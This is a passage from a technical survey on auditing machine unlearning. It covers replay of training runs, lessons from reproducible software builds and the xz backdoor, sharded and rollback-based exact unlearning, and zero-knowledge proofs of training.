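In the toy run, listing A and C in place of E and F would make A and C appear twice in the first pass through the data and F not at all. A verifier who knows the seed can tell, without replaying anything, that it doesn't produce this shuffle. Choi and colleagues also require the seed to be derived from the dataset, so removing a record changes the whole run. The old checkpoints then can't pass as the result of training without the forget set, and a developer who retrains can't pick minibatches to imitate the old ones.

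The developer can still try several seeds and keep the run it likes best. But to try a thousand seeds it must carry out a thousand complete runs, and it can choose only among those, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose freely at every step.

Thudi and colleagues doubted that rules of this kind would be enough. A ban on editing transcripts wouldn't stop a developer from creating a new transcript, and a rule that each developer may train only once would be hard to enforce. They pointed out that even a cryptographic proof of each step establishes only which data went into the computation, and the developer may have picked those data to imitate other data. They suggested controlling where the data come from. A fixed order doesn't control the source, but it blocks the method their own attack used. It also fits their conclusion, because the verifier then checks a complete algorithm, including the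 rule that selects the data.

Duplicates remain a problem even for an exact replay with a fixed order. Records B and H in the toy run both have the value 4. If H's owner wants it removed, a developer can replace it with a second copy of B and get the same checkpoints, bit for bit. Thudi and colleagues ask whether a developer with two identical records should have to change the model when only one of the owners objects. A replay can't settle that question, because training on H and training on a second copy of B produce the same weights.

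A developer also can't make a commitment retroactively. If a model has already been trained without one, the verifier has only the developer's word for the order of the data, and has to rely on a tight tolerance or a test like Baluta's to rule out other explanations.

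## What reproducible software builds show from practice

Replaying training runs is still mostly experimental, but software distributors already check their products by rebuilding them. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file a computer runs. Most users of free software download ready-made binaries. They can read the source but can't tell whether the binary came from it. Someone who controls the machine that compiles the binary could therefore add malicious code that isn't in the source.

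A reproducible build lets other people check the build machine's work. Under the Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the resulting files bit for bit. They can then check the files by comparing two hashes. The project's notes on the definition also require "no specialized comparator", so developers must remove harmless differences during the build instead of allowing for them in the comparison, which leaves no tolerance for a forger to exploit.

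### How Debian made its builds repeatable

Two compilations of the same source normally differ for mundane reasons. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the free operating system Debian, Levsen (2026) lists timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by the build path. The build path is the folder in which the compiler ran, and it can end up inside the binary. File order, time zones, language settings and random numbers also cause differences.

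Most of these have simple fixes. Build tools can read a fixed date from a setting instead of the clock, and sort files before processing them. Finding every place that needs a fix takes much longer. Volunteers use one tool that exposes hidden dependence on the file system by making it behave unpredictably, and another that shows where two binaries differ. By May 2026 they had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs in Debian.

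Debian records the software versions used in each official build, rather than trying to eliminate their effect. The record is a file that accompanies the build, and a rebuilder uses it to fetch the same versions, repeat the build and compare the results. Debian also runs a stress test that deliberately varies the environment. In a follow-up to the release team's announcement on reproducibility, Gevers (2026) says that some people call the rebuild test "easy", but that it checks what users care about, which is whether others can reproduce the binaries they actually run.

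Levsen counts five or six independent rebuilding services for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. Reproducible Builds (2026) described a June demonstration of a Debian system that refuses to install a package until a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed it. An attacker would then have to compromise several organisations instead of one.

In May 2026, Debian began requiring packages to be reproducible, which it had previously only recommended. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that stop being reproducible, from moving towards the next release. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

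### How many builds match

The Debian figures below are from Levsen's talk. The others are from studies that Reproducible Builds summarised in its monthly reports for 2026.

| Software | Share that rebuilds bit for bit |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PC processors | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, same processors | 95.6% |
| Security updates to the current release, same processors | 82.7% |
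| Nix package collection, best recent year (2024) | up to 93% |
| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker images built without special configuration | 2.7% of those that build at all |

The Nix figures suggest that recording the environment isn't enough to reproduce a build exactly. Nix describes every dependency of a package precisely, and researchers could nearly always reconstruct old Nix build environments. But far fewer of the early packages came out identical when rebuilt, though that share rose over the years. Srivastava and colleagues had the same problem when they trained on different GPUs.

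Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, did worst in a study of 2,000 code repositories that Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February. Changing the build configuration raised the share of identical images to only about 21%.

Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, tests whether apps are reproducible when it publishes them. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in July that Nanni, Malka and colleagues later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the original set passed again. Most of the failures came from dependencies that were no longer available.

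### When every rebuilder uses the same compiler

Matching hashes are reassuring only if a fault would not affect every rebuilder in the same way. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a fault that would. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and made the compiled version accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen this, so a second alteration made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations again. An attacker can compile this version once, install it, and then delete the malicious lines from the source. Every new compiler built from the clean source with the infected compiler will still be infected.

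Rebuilding doesn't expose the attack, because everyone who starts with the infected compiler gets the same infected file.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect it with a second compiler. In the simplest case, compiler A claims to be the result of compiling its own source, and T is an unrelated compiler. The test has three steps:

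1. Compile A's source with T. The resulting compiler, X, is a different file from A because T translates code differently, but it should behave as A's source specifies.
2. Compile A's source again, this time with X, to get Y.
3. Compare Y with A.

If A contains no hidden code, both files come from the same source through compilers that behave identically, so they should match bit for bit. If A contains Thompson's hidden code, Y lacks it and the files differ. Wheeler proved this formally and tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The test detected an attack planted in one of the four, a small compiler. The method requires that A's source compiles the same way every time and that T doesn't contain the same hidden code.

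A verifier who replays training with the developer's libraries, drivers and type of GPU could similarly miss a hidden fault in any of them, because the fault would affect both the record and the replay. Repeating the computation on unrelated equipment would help, but only if honest runs produce exactly the same results on both. The language model *OPEN-1B* meets this condition, since its training steps repeat exactly on different makers' chips. A fault in one vendor's arithmetic would then go unnoticed only if the other vendors' chips had it too.

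### The xz backdoor

Rebuilders also work from the same source code. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems use. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about three years gaining the maintainer's trust (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*).

According to Freund's disclosure, which Delalande (2024) quotes in full in a reply, most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that activated it appeared only in the release tarballs, the source archives that the project publishes for distributors to compile. During the build, the script unpacked the hidden code and added it to a library that the remote login program ssh loads on Debian and some other systems. It did so only when it detected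 a Debian or similar package build, a restriction Freund thought was meant to hinder investigators.

Debian's rebuilders would not have detected the backdoor. The official build and the rebuild start from the same tarball, so either both contain it or neither does, as a developer pointed out on a mailing list run by the GNU free software project (2024).

Rebuilding did help check whether Debian's own build machines, some of which had run the compromised xz, had corrupted other packages. Less than eleven hours after Freund's message, *Reproducible Builds for recent Debian security updates* (Cascadian, 2024) reported that rebuilds of eleven security updates and the repaired xz all matched Debian's files bit for bit. Cascadian warned that the rebuilding machine might also have run the compromised version. Reproducible Builds (2024) concluded that Debian could say "with some confidence" that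 nobody had interfered with those builds.

Malka showed how a different comparison could have caught the backdoor. Malka compiled xz from the tarball and again from the repository, which should give identical files if the tarball adds nothing that affects the result. The files were identical at first because Malka used NixOS, which didn't meet the conditions for activating the backdoor. When Malka set one variable to imitate a targeted system, the library built from the tarball came out 48 kilobytes larger.

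Others have worked on the differences between repositories and tarballs. Josefsson (2025) argues in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* that reviewers should spend their time on the source in the repository instead of auditing the many generated files in tarballs. Debaudit checks whether Debian's source packages match the original source. Lucas Nussbaum announced the service in a project update reposted on longform.social.

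Closing this gap forces an attacker to put the malicious code where everyone can read it, but readers may still miss it. Adrian (2024) made this point on a Debian mailing list by attaching the altered xz script and asking whether colleagues could find the malicious part without help. More generally, Levsen notes that insecure software remains insecure even when it is built reproducibly. Freund found the xz backdoor by investigating the finished software after noticing that ssh logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

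The same limit applies to training. If a developer lists poisoned documents accurately, every replay will match. Training also has a counterpart to the tarball, the packed files of tokens that developers produce beforehand by filtering and converting raw documents. A transcript may contain hashes of only these files, in which case a replay would succeed even if the forget set had been removed from the list of documents but not from the files. A verifier who wants to support claim 4, that the forget set is absent from the chain, therefore has to repeat the conversion as well.

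### Signatures and provenance records

Checking a signature takes much less work than repeating a build. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, supports standards for signing both models and records of how software was made. Under its model-signing standard, first released in 2025, a publisher signs a list of the hashes of a model's files. Users can then confirm who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but the signature doesn't show how the publisher made the model.

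SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, covers the build itself. The service that runs the build produces a provenance record naming the resulting file, the build process and the inputs. At the higher levels the service signs this record, and the strictest build level requires it to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps its customers write. A model's record could name the training code and dataset. It would bear on the first three of the five claims, but the verifier would have to trust the service that signed it.

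Jia Tan signed the malicious xz tarballs, so a valid signature did not protect users from a dishonest publisher. In a paper that the Reproducible Builds project summarised in June, Bastin and Galowicz argue that independent builds with matching hashes protect better against tampering than provenance alone. They build the same software on GitHub's servers and on German government infrastructure, then compare the results. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* calls a build "verified" only if someone has independently reproduced it.

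Muto and Suzaki raise the opposite objection in another paper from the same report. A rebuild can't show which tools and inputs the original builder used, and it may reproduce a compromised build. They propose a tamper-evident record of the files the build opened. A similar record for training might show that the program had read a file containing the forget set. Replaying the listed minibatches would not show this if other data gave the same update.

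### From packages to models

Software distributors can rely on strangers to check their work because the source is public. Most commercial AI developers keep their training data secret, so only a verifier they trust, or one with legal powers, can replay the training. That may leave a single regulator doing a job that several independent groups do for Debian. With only one verifier, nobody else can tell whether it made a mistake or colluded with the developer.

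The effort required also limits the number of verifiers. Cascadian could check eleven packages in one evening but put off the web browsers Chromium and Firefox because they take so much time and disk space. Repeating a large model's training run takes far more. Checkpoints partly make up for this by letting several verifiers divide the run between them, whereas rebuilders normally repeat a package's whole build.

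A model's training environment is harder to preserve than a package's build environment. Debian keeps old versions of its software, and a rebuilder can install them on an ordinary computer. A verifier may need the same type and arrangement of GPUs that the developer used, as well as the original libraries. Someone might demand proof of erasure years after training, when the developer has replaced that equipment. F-Droid's experience suggests developers should archive the whole software environment at the time of training. Emulators such as the one by Badash and colleagues might eventually replace missing hardware.

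Software also allows an option between an exact match and a numerical tolerance, which is to remove specified differences before the comparison. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues wrote rules to do this for the Python packages, and could then accept 60.2% of rebuilds from equivalent source with one rebuilding tool and 78.9% with another. A reviewer can examine each rule and decide whether the difference it removes is harmless. There is no obvious equivalent for weights, because every weight can affect what the model does, and a tolerance allows small changes to all of them.

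*OPEN-1B* comes closest to the standard that Debian now sets for packages, at the cost of much slower training.

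## Auditing exact unlearning by retraining from clean checkpoints

Exact unlearning suits replay because it consists of ordinary training steps that leave out the forget set. Its drawback is the compute needed for retraining, which two designs reduce. The first is to train many separate models on separate parts of the data, so that each record affects only one of them. The second is to train a single model as usual, but keep enough checkpoints and logs to return to a point before the model first used the record being removed.

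### Shards and slices

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated) training in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the dataset into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between models during training. The developer then combines the models' predictions by voting or averaging. To remove a record on request, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

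The developer also divides each shard into slices. The model trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, and so on, with a checkpoint before each new slice. If the record was in slice 4, retraining starts from the checkpoint saved after slice 3.

In the one-weight example, a fully trained model learns the average of its records. With A, D, E and F in one shard and B, C, G and H in the other, the two models learn 4.5 and 6.5, which average 5.5. Removing G changes the second model to 4.67 and the average to 4.58. A single model trained on the same seven records would learn 4.57, because it would not give the smaller shard's records extra weight. SISA therefore reproduces the result of SISA training without G, which differs from the result of ordinary training without G.

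With S equal shards, one request means retraining on 1/S of the data. Slicing saves at most another third on average, because the later stages use the most data and the developer nearly always has to repeat them. If K requests arrive together, they affect several shards, and the expected share of the data to retrain on is about

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

For 20 shards, this is 5% for one request but 95% for 60. Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments used 20 shards with 50 slices each.

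| Dataset | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. The accuracy loss is so large because each model is trained on few examples of each class. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the loss. With ten shards of CIFAR-100 and a model pretrained on ImageNet, top-five accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but the developer can't remove pretraining data by retraining shards.

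### Proof of where a record was

Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest developer. They suggest that a regulator could inspect the code, and they consider this sufficient because the design keeps a removed record from influencing the other models. But a regulator can't tell from the code whether the developer ran it or which records were in each shard.

A verifier who doesn't trust the developer needs the developer to commit, before training, to a list that assigns every record to a shard and a slice. A Merkle tree makes it easy to prove that shard 7 contained a record, but proving that the other 19 shards did not is harder. If the developer sorts the hashes of each shard's records before building that shard's tree, it can prove that a record is absent by opening two neighbouring entries and showing that the record's hash would fall between them.

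The verifier also needs transcripts of all the shard models, including those the developer did not retrain, because a developer could list one set of data and train on another. After a deletion, the verifier checks the hashes of the models that were not retrained against the committed hashes and replays segments of the retraining. The replay must start from the checkpoint saved before training on the affected slice.

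The rule for combining the models' outputs can also retain information about training records. Bourtoule and colleagues tried a controller that learned how much weight to give each model on each input. It improved accuracy only modestly, and the developer would have had to retrain it whenever someone withdrew a record it had learned from. A plain vote needs no such retraining because it isn't learned from data.

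### Rolling back and replaying

Rollback keeps the ordinary single model. The developer loads the last checkpoint saved before any record in the forget set was used, then repeats the rest of the run without those records. In the toy run, that meant restarting after segment 1.

Abdullah X tested this on language models in a 2026 version of *Unlearning at Scale*. The program processes records in small groups called microbatches and adds up the gradients of several microbatches before it updates the weights. The 32-byte log entry for each microbatch therefore also records whether that microbatch is the last one before an update.

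To remove a record, the system replaces it with a placeholder and leaves every other record in its original position. The placeholder is fixed dummy text with zero weight in the loss. The system sums the losses instead of averaging them, so the placeholder doesn't change the other records' contributions. If every record in an update has been removed, the system skips that update.

The test compared two runs from the same checkpoint. The reference run followed the original plan, with placeholders in the positions of the removed records. The replay did the same but used a new data file that did not contain those records.

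| Model | Records removed | Weights compared | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 20 to 1,013 of 20,256, in four patterns | 162,322,944 | RTX A6000 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 of 20,256 | 2,775,208,960 | A100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 1,498,482,688 | RTX A6000 |

The Pythia models were trained on Wikipedia text, and the Llama model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictional authors. In every case, the two runs produced bit-for-bit identical weights and identical optimizer states. Replays with nothing removed also matched the original runs exactly.

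Each run used one GPU with fixed software and deterministic settings. Abdullah X does not claim that the method is exact on several GPUs, where the order of communication also matters. *OPEN-1B* trained on 48 GPUs and its training steps still repeat exactly, which suggests that developers could overcome this limit by accepting slower training. The reference run and the replay also shared most of their code, so a fault in that code could have affected both and gone undetected when they were compared.

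The tests covered only further training of published models. Pythia's original training data already included Wikipedia, so the removed text may well have influenced the starting weights. The exact match shows that the further training did not use the removed text again.

### What the verifier needs for a rollback

The new model's training history is the original run up to the clean checkpoint, followed by the replay. The verifier must therefore establish that no record from the forget set was used before the checkpoint. This requires the full list of records used up to that point and evidence that the list is accurate. A single unlisted use of a forget-set record would mean the checkpoint was not clean, and random replay would probably miss it.

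The verifier can replay segments after the checkpoint using the redacted data file, so it doesn't need to receive the personal data that someone has asked the developer to erase. It can also check that the new plan differs from the original log only where placeholders have replaced records.

To show which step used a record, the developer opens that step's log entry and supplies the record identifiers. The entry's tag is a hash of these identifiers, and in Abdullah X's system it has only 64 bits. A developer who planned to cheat could easily use a modern computer to find two lists with the same hash, one with the record and one without, in a few billion attempts. The developer should therefore also commit to the full list with a longer hash.

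Someone outside the company should hold that commitment from the time of training. Abdullah X uses checksums to detect accidental damage but acknowledges that they can't stop an operator from replacing both a file and its recorded hash. The list of identifiers also needs protection because an identifier may reveal whose data the developer removed.

### Why repacking gives a different model

After removing the forget set, a developer might regroup the remaining records into new minibatches instead of leaving gaps in the original ones. Both are honest ways to train without the forget set, but they produce different models.

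In the toy run, removing G leaves B alone in its minibatch. If C moves up to join B, H is left alone at the end of the first pass. With similar shifts in the second pass, the final weight is 4.75. The two earlier ways of leaving B alone gave 6.0 and 4.9375. All three runs use the same seven records.

Abdullah X compared the alternatives on Pythia 160M. "Filtering" keeps the original groups but drops the removed records instead of inserting placeholders. "Repacking" closes the gaps. The table gives each resulting model's distance from the reference run. Replay with placeholders had a distance of zero in every row.

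| Records removed | Filtering | Repacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, early in the run | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 1%, in the middle | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 1%, late | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 5%, at random | 3.24 | 3.19 |

The filtering result is more surprising, because a placeholder with zero weight should not change the sum. The difference probably arises because the order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on batch size, and training then amplifies the rounding differences. A distance of 3.2 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.00025 per parameter. None of these distances measures how good a model is or how well it has forgotten data.

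A verifier who expects one of these models would wrongly reject a developer who honestly produced another. The verifier and developer must therefore agree in advance on the starting checkpoint, how to treat empty updates, and the order, grouping and arithmetic of each step.

Placeholders have an advantage for auditing because the original log determines every step of the replay, so the developer can't pick minibatches that imitate the forget set. Repacking prevents this only if it follows a fixed rule. Abdullah X doesn't argue, however, that placeholders are always the right choice.

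Rollback conflicts with Choi and colleagues' rule that the random seed must be derived from the dataset. Under that rule, deleting a record changes the seed, which makes every old checkpoint unusable. A verifier who allows rollback therefore has to accept the original dataset's seed. That seed reveals practically nothing about the removed record, but using it departs from training as if the record had never existed.

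### How much of the run a rollback repeats

Suppose the run goes through its data once and the m removed records are scattered evenly at random. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches of equal average length. Rollback saves only the stretch before the earliest removed record, so even with a checkpoint immediately before that record, the expected share to repeat is

m / (m + 1)

The next table compares this with retraining whole shards in a 20-shard SISA system without slices.

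| Records removed together | Rollback | 20 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 9 | 90% | 37% |
| 20 | 95% | 64% |
| 99 | 99% | 99% |

Abdullah X's timings fit the formula. The earliest of the 1,013 records removed from Pythia 2.8B appeared in the second update, so the formula predicts repeating 99.9% of the run. The replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

Rollback is even less useful when training makes several passes through the data, because every record appears in the first pass. With e passes, the expected share of the run that must be repeated to remove m records rises to 1 − 1/(e(m + 1)). Removing a single record from a five-pass run would mean repeating 90% of the run on average.

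Handling requests together saves a lot of compute. In a single-pass run, 99 separate rollbacks would take about as much compute as 50 full runs, while a single rollback for all 99 would take just under one. But the GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", which limits how long a developer can wait to collect requests. Abdullah X tested only single deletions, and each deletion in a series would also require replacing every later checkpoint.

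The developer can reduce the amount of retraining by planning where to put data that people are likely to withdraw. When Abdullah X removed 1% of the records from late in the run, the replay covered only 41% of the run. Bourtoule and colleagues instead grouped the records most likely to be withdrawn into a few small shards, using assumed request rates for three countries. This reduced the expected retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%.

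### Removable parts in language models

Training many complete language models is rarely practical. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a review of methods and evaluation, the obstacles are the special training process and the extra storage. Answering a question also takes more computation, because every shard's model has to process it (*Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs*, 2024). Most current systems therefore keep one large base model frozen and confine the removable data to smaller parts added to it.

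In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) use adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify the base model's layers. They train one layer's adapter on slice 1 of the training data, the next layer's on slices 1 and 2, and so on, freezing each adapter once it is trained. If someone withdraws a record from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones, without retraining anything.

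Before any deletions, Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had average accuracy scores over eight tests within about a quarter of a point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. Each deletion can then remove more of what the model learned. To limit this loss, the developer trains several versions with the slices in different orders and uses whichever keeps the most. In one test with five shards and 32 slices, eight versions let the system handle 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed full retraining.

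The verifier can easily check the deletion, because the remaining adapters should have the same hashes as before. The verifier still needs transcripts showing which slices each adapter was trained on. It must also check that the base model stayed frozen and that nobody merged the adapters into it.

In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the base model separately on each user's data and add all the resulting weight changes together. To remove a user's data, the developer repeats that user's fine-tuning, which took 20 steps in most experiments, and subtracts the resulting weight change. A verifier could repeat all 20 steps with little compute.

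Simply merging hundreds of models damages them. With 200 invented authors from TOFU, the merged model gave the correct answers an average probability of 9%. The full method raised this to 94% by giving each user a mask that selects the weights to use for that user's queries. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, it still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all the data. With 500 users, the masks take about as much storage as 16 copies of the model.

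The subtraction is exact in algebra, but floating-point numbers can lose digits when a program adds a value and later subtracts it. A verifier who wants a bitwise match would need to use a number format that avoids this loss or sum the remaining changes again. The retraining must also reproduce the original change exactly, and Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that this requires identical software and hardware.

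Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, also delete records by subtraction, but they subtract from stored totals used to correct a predictor's output. Some deletions still require a full rebuild. In one version, the guarantee covers only a record's label and the unlabelled input remains in use, so a verifier has to know whether the person asked to remove the label or the input.

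*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a separate module. Every owner starts from the same public model and trains only its own module, and a router selects which modules process each word. Removing an owner's data means deleting its module. In a test with four datasets, the combined model scored an average of 47.8 over 24 tasks. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 but took twice the computation. With the same computation as the combined model and half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3.

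This works well for an owner who withdraws a whole collection, but removing a single document means retraining a module, which took 50 billion tokens in the original training. The developer can improve the router by tuning it on public text that a classifier picked for its resemblance to the private collections, but the tuned router may then keep a trace of a collection after its module is removed. Skipping the tuning avoids this problem but lowers the average to 46.7.

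Shared choices of this kind can undermine exactness in other systems. APA, which *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes as exact, retrains only the adapters of the affected shards in a recommendation system. Kuo and colleagues object that APA forms its shards by clustering the data, so removing one user could change the clusters and the developer may have to repeat the whole procedure. A verifier therefore has to check how the developer chose the shards as well as what they contain.

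### Logging from the start, copies and paraphrases

None of these designs helps with a model whose developer did not prepare for deletion. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such training-time methods can't be applied to finished models, and that most of them cover only the further training of a pretrained base. Those methods can't unlearn the data used to train the base model itself. Rollback also requires the retained records in their original form, and Kuo and colleagues' subtraction requires the user's data to be available until deletion.

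Even when the logs are complete, copies of a deleted text can remain in the training data. A deletion request usually names one version of a text, while the retain set may contain reposts, quotations and translations, each with a different hash. A proof that the named record is absent does not cover these copies. In the original version of the system, Abdullah X proposed searching for near-duplicates and paraphrases and removing them as well. This lengthens the replay after a rollback, from an expected 50% of the run for a single document to 95% for one with 19 scattered copies. Someone also has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as copies, and the verifier has to check the search.

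Related facts can remain in the dataset after every copy of a record is gone. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that exact unlearning does not prevent someone from inferring information about a deleted record from the rest of the dataset. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that models that no longer recall a fact directly can often recover it by reasoning through related facts. A model can also reproduce text it never trained on. When Shi and colleagues gave a model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents that were not in its training data, it completed about 0.1% of them almost word for word, apparently because the openings largely determined what came next.

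## Cryptographic proofs that an unlearning procedure was carried out

A verifier who replays a retraining run needs the data, the checkpoints and suitable GPUs, and usually checks only some of the segments. With a zero-knowledge proof, anyone can check that every step followed the agreed program, without rerunning the training or seeing the data or the weights. A dishonest developer can't exploit the small mismatches that replay tolerates or the segments it leaves unchecked. However, the developer has to produce the proof, which can take thousands of times as long as the training itself.

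### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems work on equations between whole numbers, so the developer has to rewrite the training program in that form. The first step of the toy run started from w = 0 and m = 0 and used records A and D, which are 2 and 8. If g is the average gradient and w′ and m′ are the new values, three equations describe the step:

2g = 2w − A − D

2m′ = m + 2g

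2w′ = 2w − m′

Only g = −5, m′ = −5 and w′ = 2.5 satisfy all three. Other equations recompute the hashes of the records and checkpoints and require the results to match the published hashes, so the developer can't use G in place of D. The developer then proves that it knows numbers that satisfy every equation.

These equations are called constraints, and a proof with more of them generally takes longer to make. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) uses a format in which each constraint requires the product of two sums of the unknown numbers to equal a third sum. Hashing also needs constraints, so the paper uses a hash function that suits such proofs, because standard ones such as the SHA family would be much slower.

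The value 2.5 is not a whole number, so the program might store it as 2,500 thousandths. This format, called fixed point, needs extra constraints for rounding. For example, multiplying 1.234 by 2.345 becomes 1,234 × 2,345 = 2,893,730 millionths, which the program has to convert back to thousandths. The developer supplies the quotient 2,893 and the remainder 730, and proves that 2,893 × 1,000 + 730 equals the product and that the remainder is between 0 and 999.

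Floating-point arithmetic would need many more constraints, because every addition requires aligning two numbers of different magnitude and rounding the result. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to express as constraints in either format. The developer can instead prove that each input-output pair appears in a table of correct values, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey of the resources such proofs require.

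Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point version of the training, which is not the computation GPUs normally run. A developer who trained in BF16 and then proved a fixed-point run would have a proof about a slightly different model. The developer would have to release that second model, or the verifier would have to accept a tolerance between the two. One advantage of fixed point for verification is that sums of whole numbers come out the same in any order, so the rounding differences between GPUs disappear. Xia and colleagues list as an open question whether models trained in such formats from the start stay accurate.

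### Short proofs that reveal nothing else

The proof system combines the constraints into polynomials, so the verifier doesn't have to check them one by one. A false claim leads to a polynomial that differs from the correct one, and two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the verifier tests one random point out of 10⁷⁵, a false claim has at most a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of passing.

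The developer can compute the random point from a hash of the proof so far, so the proof requires no interaction with the verifier. If replay chose the segments to check this way, a developer could repeat the draw until it missed the false ones. With this proof, repeating the draw until a false claim passed would take about 10⁶⁹ attempts.

A proof is succinct if it is short and checking it is much faster than repeating the computation. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that zero-knowledge proofs can hide the data and the weights but not the training procedure or the model's design, because these determine the constraints. They suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue certificates.

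A training run can have many thousands of steps. The developer can combine the proofs of these steps by adding the check of each step's proof to the constraints of the next step, so that the last proof covers the whole run. Kaizen, a 2024 system for deep networks that Balan and colleagues review, has this recursive structure. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) combine the proofs of individual fine-tuning steps into one per epoch, then combine those into one for the run. They report that the final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

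### Keeping a deleted record out

Eisenhofer and colleagues argue that proving the deletion step alone is not enough, because the developer may have trained the original model dishonestly, or could prove a deletion and then put the record back in the next round of training. Their protocol therefore covers every round in which the developer adds or deletes records.

The developer keeps one list of hashes for the current training records and another for the deleted ones. After each round it publishes hashes of both lists, of the model and of any other saved state. The proofs then work as follows:

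- After adding records, the developer proves that the agreed training program produced the new model, that the list of deleted records has not changed, and that no record is on both lists.
- After deleting records, it proves that the agreed unlearning program produced the new model and that the records have moved from the training list to the list of deleted records, which can only grow.
- To each person who asked for a deletion, it proves that their record is on the list of deleted records. Since the lists can't overlap, the record is not on the training list.

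The security definition is a game in which an attacker plays the developer and publishes commitments and proofs for any number of rounds, while a hypothetical program called the extractor recovers the datasets behind them. The attacker wins if every check passes and a record that it deleted in one round is back in the dataset in a later one. The protocol is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that the protocol meets this definition, assuming that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash or construct a valid proof of a false statement.

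The game covers only the exact record that someone asked to delete. Each record combines a user's identity with the data, so the same photograph has a different hash if it comes from another user or if one pixel is altered. A developer could add either version without violating the definition.

Honest users or an auditor must also verify every later round, because the developer could delete a person's record this year and add it back the next.

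The experiments used 100 artificial records with ten values each and trained for three epochs on a server with 256 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Constraints | Time to prove training | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8.1 million | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 9.0 million | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 21.9 million | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
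| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 42.0 million | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

Even the largest of these models has only about 50 weights. The checks are slow because the team chose a variant of the proof system whose checking time grows with the computation. A succinct variant cut the check for linear regression to under a second, but it raised the proving time to about 34 minutes and required a one-time preparation by the user that took eight minutes.

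The team then deleted ten of the 100 records from the linear regression model in three ways. Retraining took 4 minutes 58 seconds to prove, amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the updates that the developer recorded for the deleted records, took 2 minutes 18 seconds, and gradient ascent took 53 seconds.

The two methods that need less computation are only approximate. Amnesiac unlearning leaves some influence behind because later updates depended on the ones it subtracts. Yet for all three methods, the protocol removes the record from the training list whatever the unlearning program does to the weights, so even a program that left them unchanged would pass. Eisenhofer and colleagues leave it to the parties to agree on a meaningful program beforehand, and compare this to choosing a secure cipher for an internet connection.

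### Proving steps of larger models

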